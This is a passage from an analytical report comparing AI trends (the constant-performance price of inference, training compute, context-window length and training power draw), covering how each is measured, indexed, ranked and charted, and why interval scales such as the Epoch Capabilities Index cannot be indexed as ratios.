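|---|---|---|---|
| Games and puzzles | 39% to 43% | 7× to 10× | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| All five | 47% | 13× | 1.1 |
| Maths | 50% to 52% | 16× to 19× | 1.20 to 1.28 |

Prices don't fall smoothly within a subject either. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

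In the study's best-known example, the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question, at a score of 75%, fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months. (Roodman and Bye call the January 2025 model o3, but the release date is o3-mini's.) The unrounded costs give a 725-fold fall, or about 80× a year. That is six times the average rate, so the example is a poor choice for a typical trend line.

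A lower price per token explains only part of the drop in this example. At Luna's current output price of $1.20 per million tokens, 0.04 cents buys at most 333 tokens, or about 250 words, so Luna must have answered with very little reasoning. Even if o3-mini's output had cost as much as GPT-5.4's, $15 per million tokens, the price per token would have fallen only 12.5-fold, and the remaining 58-fold drop would have to come from using fewer tokens. That is about three-fifths of the total drop on a log scale, and the share would be larger if o3-mini was cheaper than GPT-5.4.

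#### Why the average rate fits no single score

The price of reaching a given score falls by 75× a year when the score is new and by 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology lower the price.

If the slope on the log chart falls steadily from 1.87 to 0.67 OOMs a year over those two years, it averages 1.27. The price would then fall by

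10^(2 × 1.27) ≈ 350

in the first two years, compared with 169-fold at a constant 13× a year. After that, it would fall more slowly than the average. The 13× figure therefore depends on how many new and old scores the study includes, and a sample with more new ones would give a higher rate.

This also helps explain the much wider range in an earlier study. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by between 9× and 900× a year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen by 40× a year. The fastest falls had all happened in the previous year, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last. The 900× rate is now of historical interest only, and extending it for three years would give a 729-million-fold fall.

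#### Evidence from before 2023

Roodman's detailed data start in 2023, but Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence supports a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone. In 2024, the venture capital firm a16z reached a similar result with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects: the cost of a GPT-3-level score had fallen 1,000-fold in three years, or 10× a year. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, the cost had fallen 62-fold in about 20 months, or 12× a year.

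As an investor in AI companies, a16z has an interest in showing rapid progress. It also admits that developers may have trained some models on MMLU questions, which would make cheap models look better than they are. Still, its rates are close to Roodman's, even though it used a different test and mostly older models.

### What makes a fixed score cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found a slower fall of 5× to 10× a year and tried to work out its causes. They collected archived prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. They then used regression to estimate how much that cost fell each year for a given score.

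The main results use only models that were the cheapest or best of their time, which means that no earlier model had both a higher score and a lower cost:

| Benchmark | All models | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
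| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | too few models | too few models |

The software result is too uncertain to use, since a factor below 1 would mean that prices had risen.

The open-weight column is meant to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If closed models' prices fall faster than open-weight prices, their developers are probably accepting lower profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues then divide by the yearly improvement in hardware. They attribute the remaining 3× or so to better algorithms, a category that here includes better training data and more efficient model designs.

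On a log scale, these steps split the fall for GPQA Diamond into about 70% algorithms, 21% hardware and 9% competition. For the maths test, the shares are 48%, 15% and 37%. The estimated reduction from algorithms is almost the same size on both tests, so most of the difference between 5.3× and 11.7× comes from competition.

Gundlach and colleagues adjust for hardware by assuming that its cost falls 30% a year, which is a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. But the Epoch AI study they cite found, according to its title, that *performance per dollar* improves by 30%, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the remaining gain from 3.2× to about 3.5×, a minor change given the width of the intervals.

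*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that developers can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, so some of the algorithmic gain also adds to training costs. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation, or on far more text than usual. The paper cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. Part of the fall in price therefore comes from the growth in training compute.

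Gundlach and colleagues at MIT give three reasons why they found slower cost declines than Epoch AI did in March 2025. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data leave out the unusual early period, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Both studies find that the cost of reaching a high score falls faster than the cost of reaching a low one. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost fell 31× a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× a year for the lowest.

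### Zhu's index for the whole market

Roodman and Gundlach look for the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu instead measures how prices changed across all the models on sale, adjusting for quality as a statistical agency would for computers or cars.

Zhu first combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability score per model. A regression then relates each model's price to its capability and the month:

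log price = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects show how the price of a given capability changes over time. The change in the month effect is also equal to the change in average log price minus b times the change in average capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, while the gain in capability was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted change was therefore

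0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51

In other words, sellers charged slightly more on average, but for much better models.

| Zhu's estimate | Fall per year in natural logs | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 0.07 | 1.07× |
| Adjusted for capability | 0.51 | 1.67× |
| 95% interval for the adjusted rate | 0.11 to 0.89 | 1.12× to 2.4× |

The first version of the paper gave higher figures, 0.10 for unchanged models and 0.73 after adjustment. It included August 2026, when Zhu switched from archived price pages to live ones. The index fell sharply that month, but models priced in both July and August showed a median change of zero. The revised version from November 2026 therefore ends in July.

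The index fell in a few steps. Half of the drop came in February and September 2025. New models caused the drop in both months, including DeepSeek-R1 in February and two small versions of GPT-5 in September. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

#### The contamination check

If a benchmark's questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well without being more capable. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. The test worked for nine of them, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would cause that pattern, but other differences between old and new models could too.

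Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price fall slowed from 0.51 to 0.34 a year (1.4× a year), and its interval then included zero. The estimate changed because the regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. Without the six benchmarks, a given gain in capability was worth less money, so the same new models lowered the adjusted price by less.

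Contamination could also distort the fixed-score studies. If newer models have seen more of the GPQA Diamond questions, a cheap model might reach 75% without matching the general ability of the older model it replaces, and the measured price would fall faster than the price of that ability. Zhu's check can't be applied directly to Roodman's 13×, but it is a good reason to prefer a rate based on several benchmarks.

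### Why 13× and 1.67× can both be right

In natural logs, Roodman's 13× is 2.56 a year and Zhu's estimate is 0.51, a gap of 2.05. Other published results give a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from the period, the models included and the definition of price:

| Source of the gap | Comparison | Effect per year in logs | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | An OECD index for March 2023 to January 2025 fell 0.88 a year instead of 0.51 | 0.37 | 18% |
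| Models included | Zhu's cheapest highly capable model fell 0.84 a year instead of 0.51 | 0.33 | 16% |
| Definition and everything else | What remains | 1.35 | 66% |

The period probably matters least. The 725-fold price drop from o3-mini to Luna happened almost entirely within Zhu's 18 months, so the price of reaching some scores was falling very fast while Zhu's index fell slowly.

The main difference in definition is that Roodman measures the cost per question and Zhu the price per token. When a new model needs a tenth of the tokens to reach a score, Roodman's price falls tenfold and Zhu's main index doesn't change. Gundlach and colleagues also count tokens, and their results suggest how large this effect might be. Their GPQA Diamond rate of 5.3× has a natural log of 1.67, twice Zhu's 0.84 for the cheapest capable model. That difference of 0.83 would be about 40% of the gap between Roodman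 and Zhu, so a reasonable range for the share explained by the definition is 40% to 66%.

The share due to the choice of models could be much larger than 16%. Zhu has usage records for 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025. Their quality-adjusted price per token fell 7× a year (1.94 in natural logs), or 22× (3.07) when weighted by usage. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, and Zhu used a different version of the index. But the result suggests that prices fell fastest for the models people used most, while an average over every model on sale includes many that few people buy.

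The two rates suit different purposes. A statistician adjusting a national price index needs a rate like Zhu's, while a buyer willing to switch to the cheapest adequate model gets one closer to Roodman's.

### Cost per completed task

A model that answers half its questions correctly has to try twice, on average, for each correct answer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, include this in the price:

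cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per success, while one that costs 30 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs 33 cents. The first model is still cheaper per success, provided that somebody can tell right answers from wrong ones at no cost. Gundlach and colleagues report that cost per success fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one maths test and 3.2 a year on another.

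Gundlach and colleagues also find that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen by 3× to 18× a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as many, the best result costs ten times as much. A customer who always wants the best model can therefore pay more every year even as any given level of performance gets cheaper.

For a fixed standard of work, the available figures show falls, though some are hard to generalise from:

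- OpenAI reports that Luna matches leading models from a year earlier for about 6 cents on the dollar per task, which is a 17-fold fall in a year. This is close to Roodman's average, but OpenAI was promoting its own product.
- CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* finds that the cost per task at a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's index fell from $1.22 to 2.2 cents between February and August 2026. At that rate the price would fall about 3,000-fold in a year, but the same post expects a 100-fold fall to take about a year. A six-month fall for one new level of performance is too short to turn into a yearly rate.

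Zhu's revised paper withdraws its earlier result for the price per completed task because the data don't establish it. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. One version of the resulting index rises by 0.31 a year in logs, but its interval runs from a 1.8-fold yearly fall to a 4.3-fold rise. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's study, so they can't be used to test the 13× rate.

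### Are the prices subsidised?

AI companies have raised a lot of money from investors and may be using some of it to sell access below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr argues that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses. None of the studies has data on developers' profit margins, so they can't rule this out.

A subsidy only changes the slope if it grows, though. If developers had always charged half of what a model costs to run, prices and costs would fall at the same rate. For a true fall in cost of 5× a year to look like 13× over three years, prices relative to costs would have to fall by

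(13 / 5)³ ≈ 18

A developer that broke even at the start would have to charge less than 6% of its costs by the end. Some might do that for one model for a while, but the whole market is unlikely to have done so. The prices of open-weight models are further evidence against this. Many companies that host these models didn't develop them and have less reason to sell below cost, yet their prices for a fixed score still fell about 4.6× a year.

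Subsidies or falling margins could matter a lot for a single price, however. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on its developer forum, credited 20% lower serving costs and over 15% better efficiency in generating tokens. Even if these are separate savings that multiply, costs fell by only about 30%:

0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70

The announced savings would justify a price for Luna about 3.5 times the one OpenAI chose. Either OpenAI had been making a large profit on Luna, or it found other savings, or it now sells Luna at a loss. The mid-range Terra model got a 20% cut, which the savings could easily cover. Axios notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI at the time, which may explain why Luna's cut was so much larger.

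This affects the 725-fold example too. Roodman and Bye's "just under 18 months" after 31 January 2025 could refer to either Luna's launch or its price cut on 30 July. If the 0.04 cents is based on the lower price, that pricing decision accounts for a factor of five, and the fall at launch was only about 145-fold.

### Benchmark scores are not work

Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, Mira, points out that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who approves the result. Suppose a task costs $1 in AI use and $4 in a reviewer's time. If the AI use becomes 13 times cheaper, the total cost of the finished task falls by only 18%, from $5 to $4.08.

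On the other hand, plenty of useful work is narrow and easy to check. CatalystNeuro uses models to read about 10,000 scientific papers and identify which ones reused a particular kind of data. In August 2026, the job cost a little over $100 with a model as capable as the best ones from that spring. At March prices, it would have cost several thousand dollars. The saving is real in cases like this because no one has to review every answer.

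Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy and say their numbers aren't exact, so it is sensible to label the line as the price of a test score rather than the price of work.

### The missing 2020 value

Most constant-performance prices can't have a 2020 baseline. No model in 2020 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, so that score had no price. Extending the 13×-a-year trend back from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to GPT-3's release in May 2020 gives about $47,000, but GPT-3 couldn't have reached 75% at any price.

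MMLU is the useful exception, because GPT-3 has a score on it. Epoch AI's price table uses 43.9% as the GPT-3 level. A chart can start with GPT-3's own price and then track the price of the cheapest model that matches its score. The a16z estimate of a 1,000-fold price drop between November 2021 and November 2024 uses almost exactly this method.

That still leaves the months between GPT-3's release and November 2021, during which OpenAI gave only some customers access. If an archived price page shows that the price didn't change in that time, the line can start at 1 in 2020 and stay flat until late 2021. Otherwise it should start in November 2021, with a note that its baseline is later than the other lines' baselines.

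After 2024, GPT-3's level stops being a useful guide, since few buyers want a model that weak. The chart maker can join on the rate for newer and harder scores, as statistical agencies do when an old product disappears from the shops. From November 2024 to Luna's release in July 2026 is about 1.7 years, so at 13× a year the index would reach

1,000 × 13^1.67 ≈ 72,000

The joined line no longer shows the price of one fixed thing. It shows how fast buyers' costs fell for performance that was fairly recent at each date. The result also depends heavily on the rate:

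| Price line, inverted (GPT-3 = 1) | Last date | Final index |
|---|---|---|
| List price of a leading OpenAI model | March 2026 | 11 |
| GPT-3-level score on MMLU | November 2024 | 1,000 |
| Same, extended at 5× a year | July 2026 | 15,000 |
| Same, extended at 13× a year | July 2026 | 72,000 |
| 13× a year from November 2021 | July 2026 | 160,000 |

### Which price to plot

The constant-performance price is the best choice for the main chart because it is the only measure that both holds quality fixed and has a usable starting point near 2020. The solid line should run from GPT-3's first price to 1,000 in November 2024. A dashed line can continue to about 72,000 in July 2026, with shading from 15,000 to 160,000. A suitable label is "Test performance per dollar, starting from GPT-3's level on MMLU".

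Roodman's measured prices belong in a separate panel that starts in 2023, ideally with one line per benchmark to show the steps and the differences between subjects. The 13× rate can appear there as a label, next to the 5× to 10× that Gundlach and colleagues found.

The list price of a leading model would work well as a thin line on the main chart because it shows how little of the fall in inference cost comes from cheaper tokens at the top of the market. Cost per completed task should stay off the chart until someone has counted the tokens used for the same tasks over several years. A note can explain that the cost of getting the best available result has been rising.

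## Drawing the four lines together and ranking them

Three of the lines can plot the record holder: the largest known training run, the longest context window of any released model and the highest estimated power draw. The price line can likewise plot the cheapest model that reaches a set test score. All four lines start from GPT-3, but the price line starts 18 months after the others because OpenAI didn't open the model to everyone until November 2021.

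### The combined table

| Series | Starting value | Latest value | Total change | OOMs | Yearly factor since the start | Recent published yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (largest known run) | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-3, May 2020 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4, July 2025 | 1,600× | 3.2 | 4.2× | 5× (top five language models, since 2020) |
| Context window (longest of any released model) | 2,048 tokens, GPT-3, May 2020 | 10 million tokens, Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | 4,900× | 3.7 | 5.8× to April 2025, 3.7× to December 2026 | 30× (mid-2023 to mid-2025) |
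| Power draw (highest estimate for any run) | 4.8 MW, GPT-3, May 2020 | 110 MW, Grok 3, February 2025 | 23× | 1.4 | 1.9× | 2.1× (top ten models, 2010 to 2025) |
| Price of a GPT-3-level score, inverted | $60 per million tokens, November 2021 | $0.06 per million tokens, November 2024 | 1,000× | 3.0 | 10× | |
| Same, extended with newer scores | As above | July 2026 | 72,000× | 4.9 | 11× | 13× (since 2023) |

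The two prices for a GPT-3-level score come from *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing that draws on the a16z estimate.

The 72,000 figure is the least certain in the table because it depends on joining a rate of 13× a year onto the measured line. Wing also reports that the price of GPT-4-level performance has fallen about 300-fold since March 2023. If that figure runs to August 2026, the fall is only about 5× a year, which matches the bottom of the shaded range for the price line. The slower rate also fits Roodman and Bye's finding that prices fall more slowly as a score gets older.

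Poleg's chart plots the base-10 logarithm of FLOP, so compute values taken from it have to be subtracted, not divided. GPT-3 belongs at 23.5 on that axis and Grok 4 at 26.7, and the difference is the 3.2 OOMs in the table. Dividing 26.7 by 23.5 would wrongly give a 14% increase in training compute.

### What the finished chart looks like

The vertical axis should run from 1 to 1 million in six equal bands, each covering a factor of ten. The horizontal axis runs from 2020 to the end of 2026. The points below are enough for a sketch. Brackets mark values interpolated or extrapolated from the price line.

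| End of month | Price, inverted | Context window | Training compute | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | no value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| November 2021 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| November 2022 | (10) | 2 | 8.6 | 1 |
| November 2023 | (100) | 98 | 67 | 4.0 |
| November 2024 | 1,000 | 980 | 160 | 4.6 |
| July 2025 | (5,500) | 4,900 | 1,600 | 23 |
| July 2026 | (72,000) | 4,900 | 1,600 | 23 |

The compute and power values between GPT-3 and Grok 3 come from Epoch AI's table of training runs with a power estimate, so any record set by a run without one would be missing.

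Training compute rises in fairly regular steps, from Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021 through Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4 to Grok 4, and a straight line fits it reasonably well. Power draw has far fewer steps. It stays flat for nearly three years, jumps fourfold with GPT-4, rises slightly when Meta's Llama 3.1 reaches 22 MW in July 2024, and jumps fivefold with Grok 3. The whole power line stays in the bottom quarter of the chart.

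Context length stays near the bottom until 2023, rises by more than three bands in just over two years, and has been flat since April 2025. It crosses the compute line five times between November 2023 and April 2025, as new records for context length and training compute alternate. If the chart ended in February 2025, just after Grok 3, compute would be slightly ahead.

Of the four lines, only price looks smooth, because its first three years have just two measured points. The actual price also fell in steps.

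The compute line stops at Grok 4 and the power line at Grok 3, with shading after each. The context length line stays solid to December 2026. The price line is dashed from November 2024, and its shading widens to a range of 15,000 to 160,000 by July 2026.

### Two rankings

| Rank | By recent published rate | By total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context window: 30× a year (1.48 OOMs) | Price: 72,000× (4.9 OOMs) |
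| 2 | Price: 13× a year (1.11 OOMs) | Context window: 4,900× (3.7 OOMs) |
| 3 | Training compute: 5× a year (0.70 OOMs) | Training compute: 1,600× (3.2 OOMs) |
| 4 | Power draw: 2.1× a year (0.32 OOMs) | Power draw: 23× (1.4 OOMs) |

Price would reach 5.4 OOMs if the 13× rate had held from November 2021 until Roodman and Bye published it in September 2026.

Context length drops to second place because its fast growth was brief. The record grew by 2.5 OOMs in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and Llama 4 Scout, but by only 1.2 in the three years before that and not at all afterwards. Price has fallen more slowly, by about 1 OOM a year, but has done so for well over four years. If context windows had kept growing 30× a year after April 2025, their total growth would have passed the total fall in price as of July 2026 within ten months, at about 147 million tokens.

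Power draw ranks last because longer runs and more efficient computing accounted for more than half of the growth in training compute between GPT-3 and Grok 3, measured on a log scale.

Context length ranks second by total change and compute third, but this order is less certain. Context length is ahead by half an order of magnitude when the two records are compared. Compute is ahead if its growth is measured by Epoch AI's trend for the top five models, which is about 10,000-fold, or 4.0 OOMs, against 3.7 for context length. Comparing the records is fairer because the 3.7 is itself based on a record, and nobody has published a similar trend for context windows going back to 2020.

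### Replacing the price measure

No other choice moves a line as far as the measure of price does:

| Measure of price | Fall per year | Rank by rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task at a fixed score | 30× | Tied for first |
| Constant-performance price, five benchmarks | 13× | Second |
| Constant-performance price, science questions only | 5.3× | Second, just ahead of compute |
| Price US businesses pay per token | 2.9× | Third |
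| Cost of a typical correct answer | At most 1.8× | Last |
| Quality-adjusted price across the market | 1.67× | Last |
| List price of a leading OpenAI model | 1.5× | Last |
| Cost of the best available result | None (rises 3× to 18×) | Last |

The 5.3× estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues and has a 90% interval of 2.4× to 11.5×, so it doesn't show clearly whether price or training compute is changing faster.

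The list price drops to last place in both rankings. Its index was 11 in March 2026, less than half of power's 23. Willison noted that month that OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens, as Google did for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000. A customer who filled a million-token window would therefore pay more than the price on the chart.

Zhu's quality-adjusted index ranks below power at its central estimate. Its rate ranges from 1.4× to 2.4× a year, depending on the correction for measurement error and the set of benchmarks, and the top of that range is just above the rate for power. The index can't be included in a ranking of total change since 2020 because it starts in January 2025.

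Data on actual spending give a result in between. Fortune (2026), citing the corporate spending platform Ramp, reports that the price American businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. At that pace, it would fall 2.9× in a year, but March was the peak, so this probably overstates the trend. Businesses were also moving to cheaper models, and frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

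Cost per task can rank at either end of the table, depending on how the term is defined. CatalystNeuro finds that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, matching the best rate for context windows. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, also finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen sharply.

The cost of a correct answer in *Razavi-Bench* has changed much less. On questions that both older and newer models answered with full credit, the median correct answer cost 5.2 cents with models from before 2026 and 3.9 cents with models released since July 2026. At least six months separate the two groups, so the fall is at most about 1.8× a year. For any single question, a correct answer now costs more, because answer length has grown faster than token prices have fallen. The overall median fell only because cheaper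 models can now answer correctly.

Cost also depends on the score a buyer wants. In the same test, a score of 95% on 150 answers costs about $8, and raising that by 3.5 percentage points to the top score costs another $20.

### Replacing the context measure

Usable length would rank far ahead of everything else by rate, at 3,000× a year, though that figure covers less than a year of data. It has no 2020 value, but GPT-3's window provides a limit, since a model can't use more text than it accepts. GPT-3's usable length was therefore at most 2,048 tokens. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 876,930 tokens, so the record has grown by at least

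876,930 / 2,048 ≈ 428

That is enough to put usable length above power. It may also be above compute, but nobody knows how much of its window GPT-3 could use. Without that one Gemini model, the best result is 141,892 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the minimum growth falls to 69-fold, still three times the figure for power. On the seven-distractor form of MRCR, the minimum growth would be only fourfold, even with the June Gemini's result.

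Llama 4 Scout's long-context results depend heavily on the test. AI Central's *The million token models* cites independent testing in which Scout's recall gets worse past 1 million tokens, while on Epoch AI's tests its accuracy fell to 80% at 464 tokens. If Scout were excluded, the chart would use Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 million tokens, with an index of 980, and context length would rank behind compute by total change.

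### Changing the dates

The table of points shows that price has only recently taken a clear lead. In November 2024 it was nearly level with context length, at 1,000 against 980. In July 2025 the two still could not be ranked, because the range for price, 2,900 to 12,000, included the context length figure of 4,900. A year later, even the bottom of the price range was three times higher than context length.

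Moving the end date to December 2026 changes the ranking by rate even more. The longest context window hasn't grown since April 2025, so its current growth factor is 1×, and it drops from first place to last. Price then comes first at 13×, followed by compute and power, if their published rates still hold. Leading general-purpose models have continued to catch up with the context record, though. According to AI Central, five frontier models reached 1 million tokens in a single quarter in early 2026, so a line for leading models rather than the record would keep rising after mid-2025.

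The starting date matters less, provided that every line uses the same one. On 1 January 2020, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a context window of 1,024 tokens, according to Rickard. Measured from the records on that date, context length has grown 9,800-fold, compute 4,500-fold and power 41-fold, the same ranking as before. If only the compute baseline moved to that date, growth would be 4,500-fold for compute and 4,900-fold for context length, nearly a tie.

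### What survives every test

Training compute outgrows power draw under every choice of data. In 2024, Epoch AI compared four ways of selecting models and found that recent compute growth was 4× to 5× a year under each. Even if the estimate of Grok 4's compute were three times too high, growth since GPT-3 would still be 3.4× a year, well above the 2.3× for power capacity at the largest data centre, the fastest-growing of the measured power series. The baseline most favourable to power growth is Google's Meena chatbot, which drew only 0.43 MW in January 2020. Grok 3's draw is 256 times that, while Grok 4's compute is 4,500 times Meena's. Compute should continue to outgrow power for as long as training runs get longer or hardware becomes more efficient.

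Advertised context windows have also grown more in total than power draw. Even for the leading general-purpose models, the context index is 513, far above power draw's 23 or the unreported 80 it might have reached by now. This comparison holds only for total change, since the context record is currently flat.

The trend that ranks first depends on the measure. Context length ranks first by published rate and price by total change, while training compute would rank first on a chart that used list prices and current rates. Power doesn't always rank last, because list prices and Zhu's index have both changed more slowly.

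### Faults to look for in other charts

A few common mistakes can move a line by more than any of the choices above:

| Mistake | Example | Index it gives | Correct index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a short-term rate back to 2020 | Context windows at 30× a year from May 2020 to April 2025 | 17 million | 4,900 |
| Plotting capacity as use | New Carlisle's 1,037 MW as the latest training run | 216 | 23 |
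| Plotting a planned site as built | Meta's Louisiana site at 2,260 MW | 470 | 23 |
| Counting only part of a price | GPT-5's input tokens without its output tokens | 48 | 17 |

The best way to check for an extended rate is to convert the end of the line back into its original unit. In the table's example, the line implies a context window of 35 billion tokens in April 2025, when the longest was 10 million. Records rise in steps, so a perfectly straight line probably shows a published rate instead of data. The chart should then give the years that rate covers.

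A stated growth rate can also differ from the rate implied by the data given with it. Rickard's list of context lengths goes from 512 tokens in 2018 to 128,000 in 2023, which is a doubling every seven and a half months. Rickard describes this as doubling every year, then proposes a rule of doubling about every two years.

Capacity and use are easy to confuse because both are measured in megawatts. A power-draw line that passes a gigawatt before the end of 2026 almost certainly shows data-centre capacity, since the highest estimate for a training run is 110 MW. Words such as "site", "campus" or "cluster" in the source also suggest capacity.

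Planned sites often get into charts through a spreadsheet. Epoch AI's supercomputer data include both existing and planned systems, and a chart maker who ignores the status column will plot both. The Louisiana entry is a particularly poor choice for the power trend because its 2,260 MW is the generating capacity of three planned gas turbines, and its listed completion date is 2030. Forecasts cause the same problem. The 4 to 16 GW predicted for 2030 would raise the power index to between 830 and 3,300, so any line that includes this forecast needs a visible break where the data end.

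The price example, from the blog post *AI Is Getting Cheaper — Fast. Here's the Data* (2026), compares 17,000 GPT-3 tokens for a dollar in 2020 with 800,000 GPT-5 tokens now, a 48-fold improvement. The GPT-5 figure works out to $1.25 per million tokens, but OpenAI charged that for input alone, and output cost $10 per million. With three input tokens for every output token, the average price is $3.44 per million and the improvement is 17-fold.

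Undated figures are the hardest to catch, because each one may have been right when written. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists the largest data centre as equivalent to 700,000 H100 chips, while its November 2026 dashboard lists 1.5 million. The summary also still lists price falls of 9× to 900× a year, a result from March 2025. A chart that copied these figures as current would understate the largest site by about half and could show prices falling about 70 times as fast as the newer average. Every point needs the date of the model or site it describes and the date the chart maker downloaded the figure.

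## What cannot be concluded from unlike quantities on one scale

The indexed lines have no units, but they still measure different things. Only some calculations with their values make sense, even when every value is correct.

### Indexing needs a true zero

An index is a ratio, so it only makes sense on a scale where zero means "none", as it does for compute, tokens, watts and dollars. S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) calls these ratio scales, and calls scales like Celsius, where zero is only a convention, interval scales. A day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as one at 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

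(The dollar has a true zero but loses value over time. Inflation of 25% to 30% since 2020 would move the price line by only about 0.1 OOMs.)

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose frontier rises by 14 points a year, is an interval scale. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then fits them all to actual scores with the formula

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

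where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Only the difference between C and D matters. Adding 100 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so the data can't show where zero should be. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and calls the result arbitrary.

Moving the zero changes every ratio. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored about 126, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174:

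| Amount subtracted from every score | GPT-4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Apparent multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 174 | 1.4× |
| 100 | 26 | 74 | 2.8× |
| 120 | 6 | 54 | 9× |

All three rows describe the same two models equally well, so a line for "capability since 2020" could end almost anywhere. It would also have no starting point in 2020, since the scores Epoch AI lists with its trend begin in February 2023.

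Scores on a single benchmark have a true zero but also a ceiling, so how high their line rose on a log scale would depend on the test chosen. GPT-4 got about 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition maths test, and GPT-5 got 91%, roughly a 90-fold rise. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 already got 92%, so no later model can improve on it by more than a factor of 1.09.

Interval scales do allow comparisons of gaps. Reasoning models have raised the ECI frontier by 14 points a year and other models by 6, so the first rate is 2.3 times the second wherever the scale's zero is set. The scale can also show a change of pace. A line rising 14 points a year from the 137 of OpenAI's o1-mini, in September 2024, would have reached 167 by November 2026, 7 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call that jump notable but point out that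 it is a single data point.

To put capability on the chart, the chart maker needs a related quantity with a true zero. One candidate is the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean

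2^(14/5) ≈ 7

or tasks seven times as long each year. The right label for such a line is "task length", since a model that can do tasks seven times as long isn't necessarily seven times as capable.

### Multiplying the lines

Multiplying two indices gives a useful result if the product of the original quantities means something. Writing out the units is a quick way to check. Watts times seconds gives energy, and dollars per token times tokens gives total cost, but FLOP times watts gives no useful quantity.

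The most useful product for AI trends is effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the training compute already on the chart. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of FLOP needed with a baseline year's methods to match one FLOP today. Multiplying the two gives the compute a developer would have needed in the baseline year to train an equally capable model.

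Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated the efficiency term with the statistical method that underlies the ECI. They combined about 40 benchmarks to score around 200 models, compared the capability trend with data on training compute, and attributed the rise that compute didn't explain to better software. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI used a central estimate of 3× to calculate the best length for a training run, and other estimates go as low as 2×.

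With physical compute growing 5× a year, and 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, those estimates give:

| Yearly gain in algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Total from GPT-3 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× a year | 55,000× |
| 3× | 15× a year | 430,000× |
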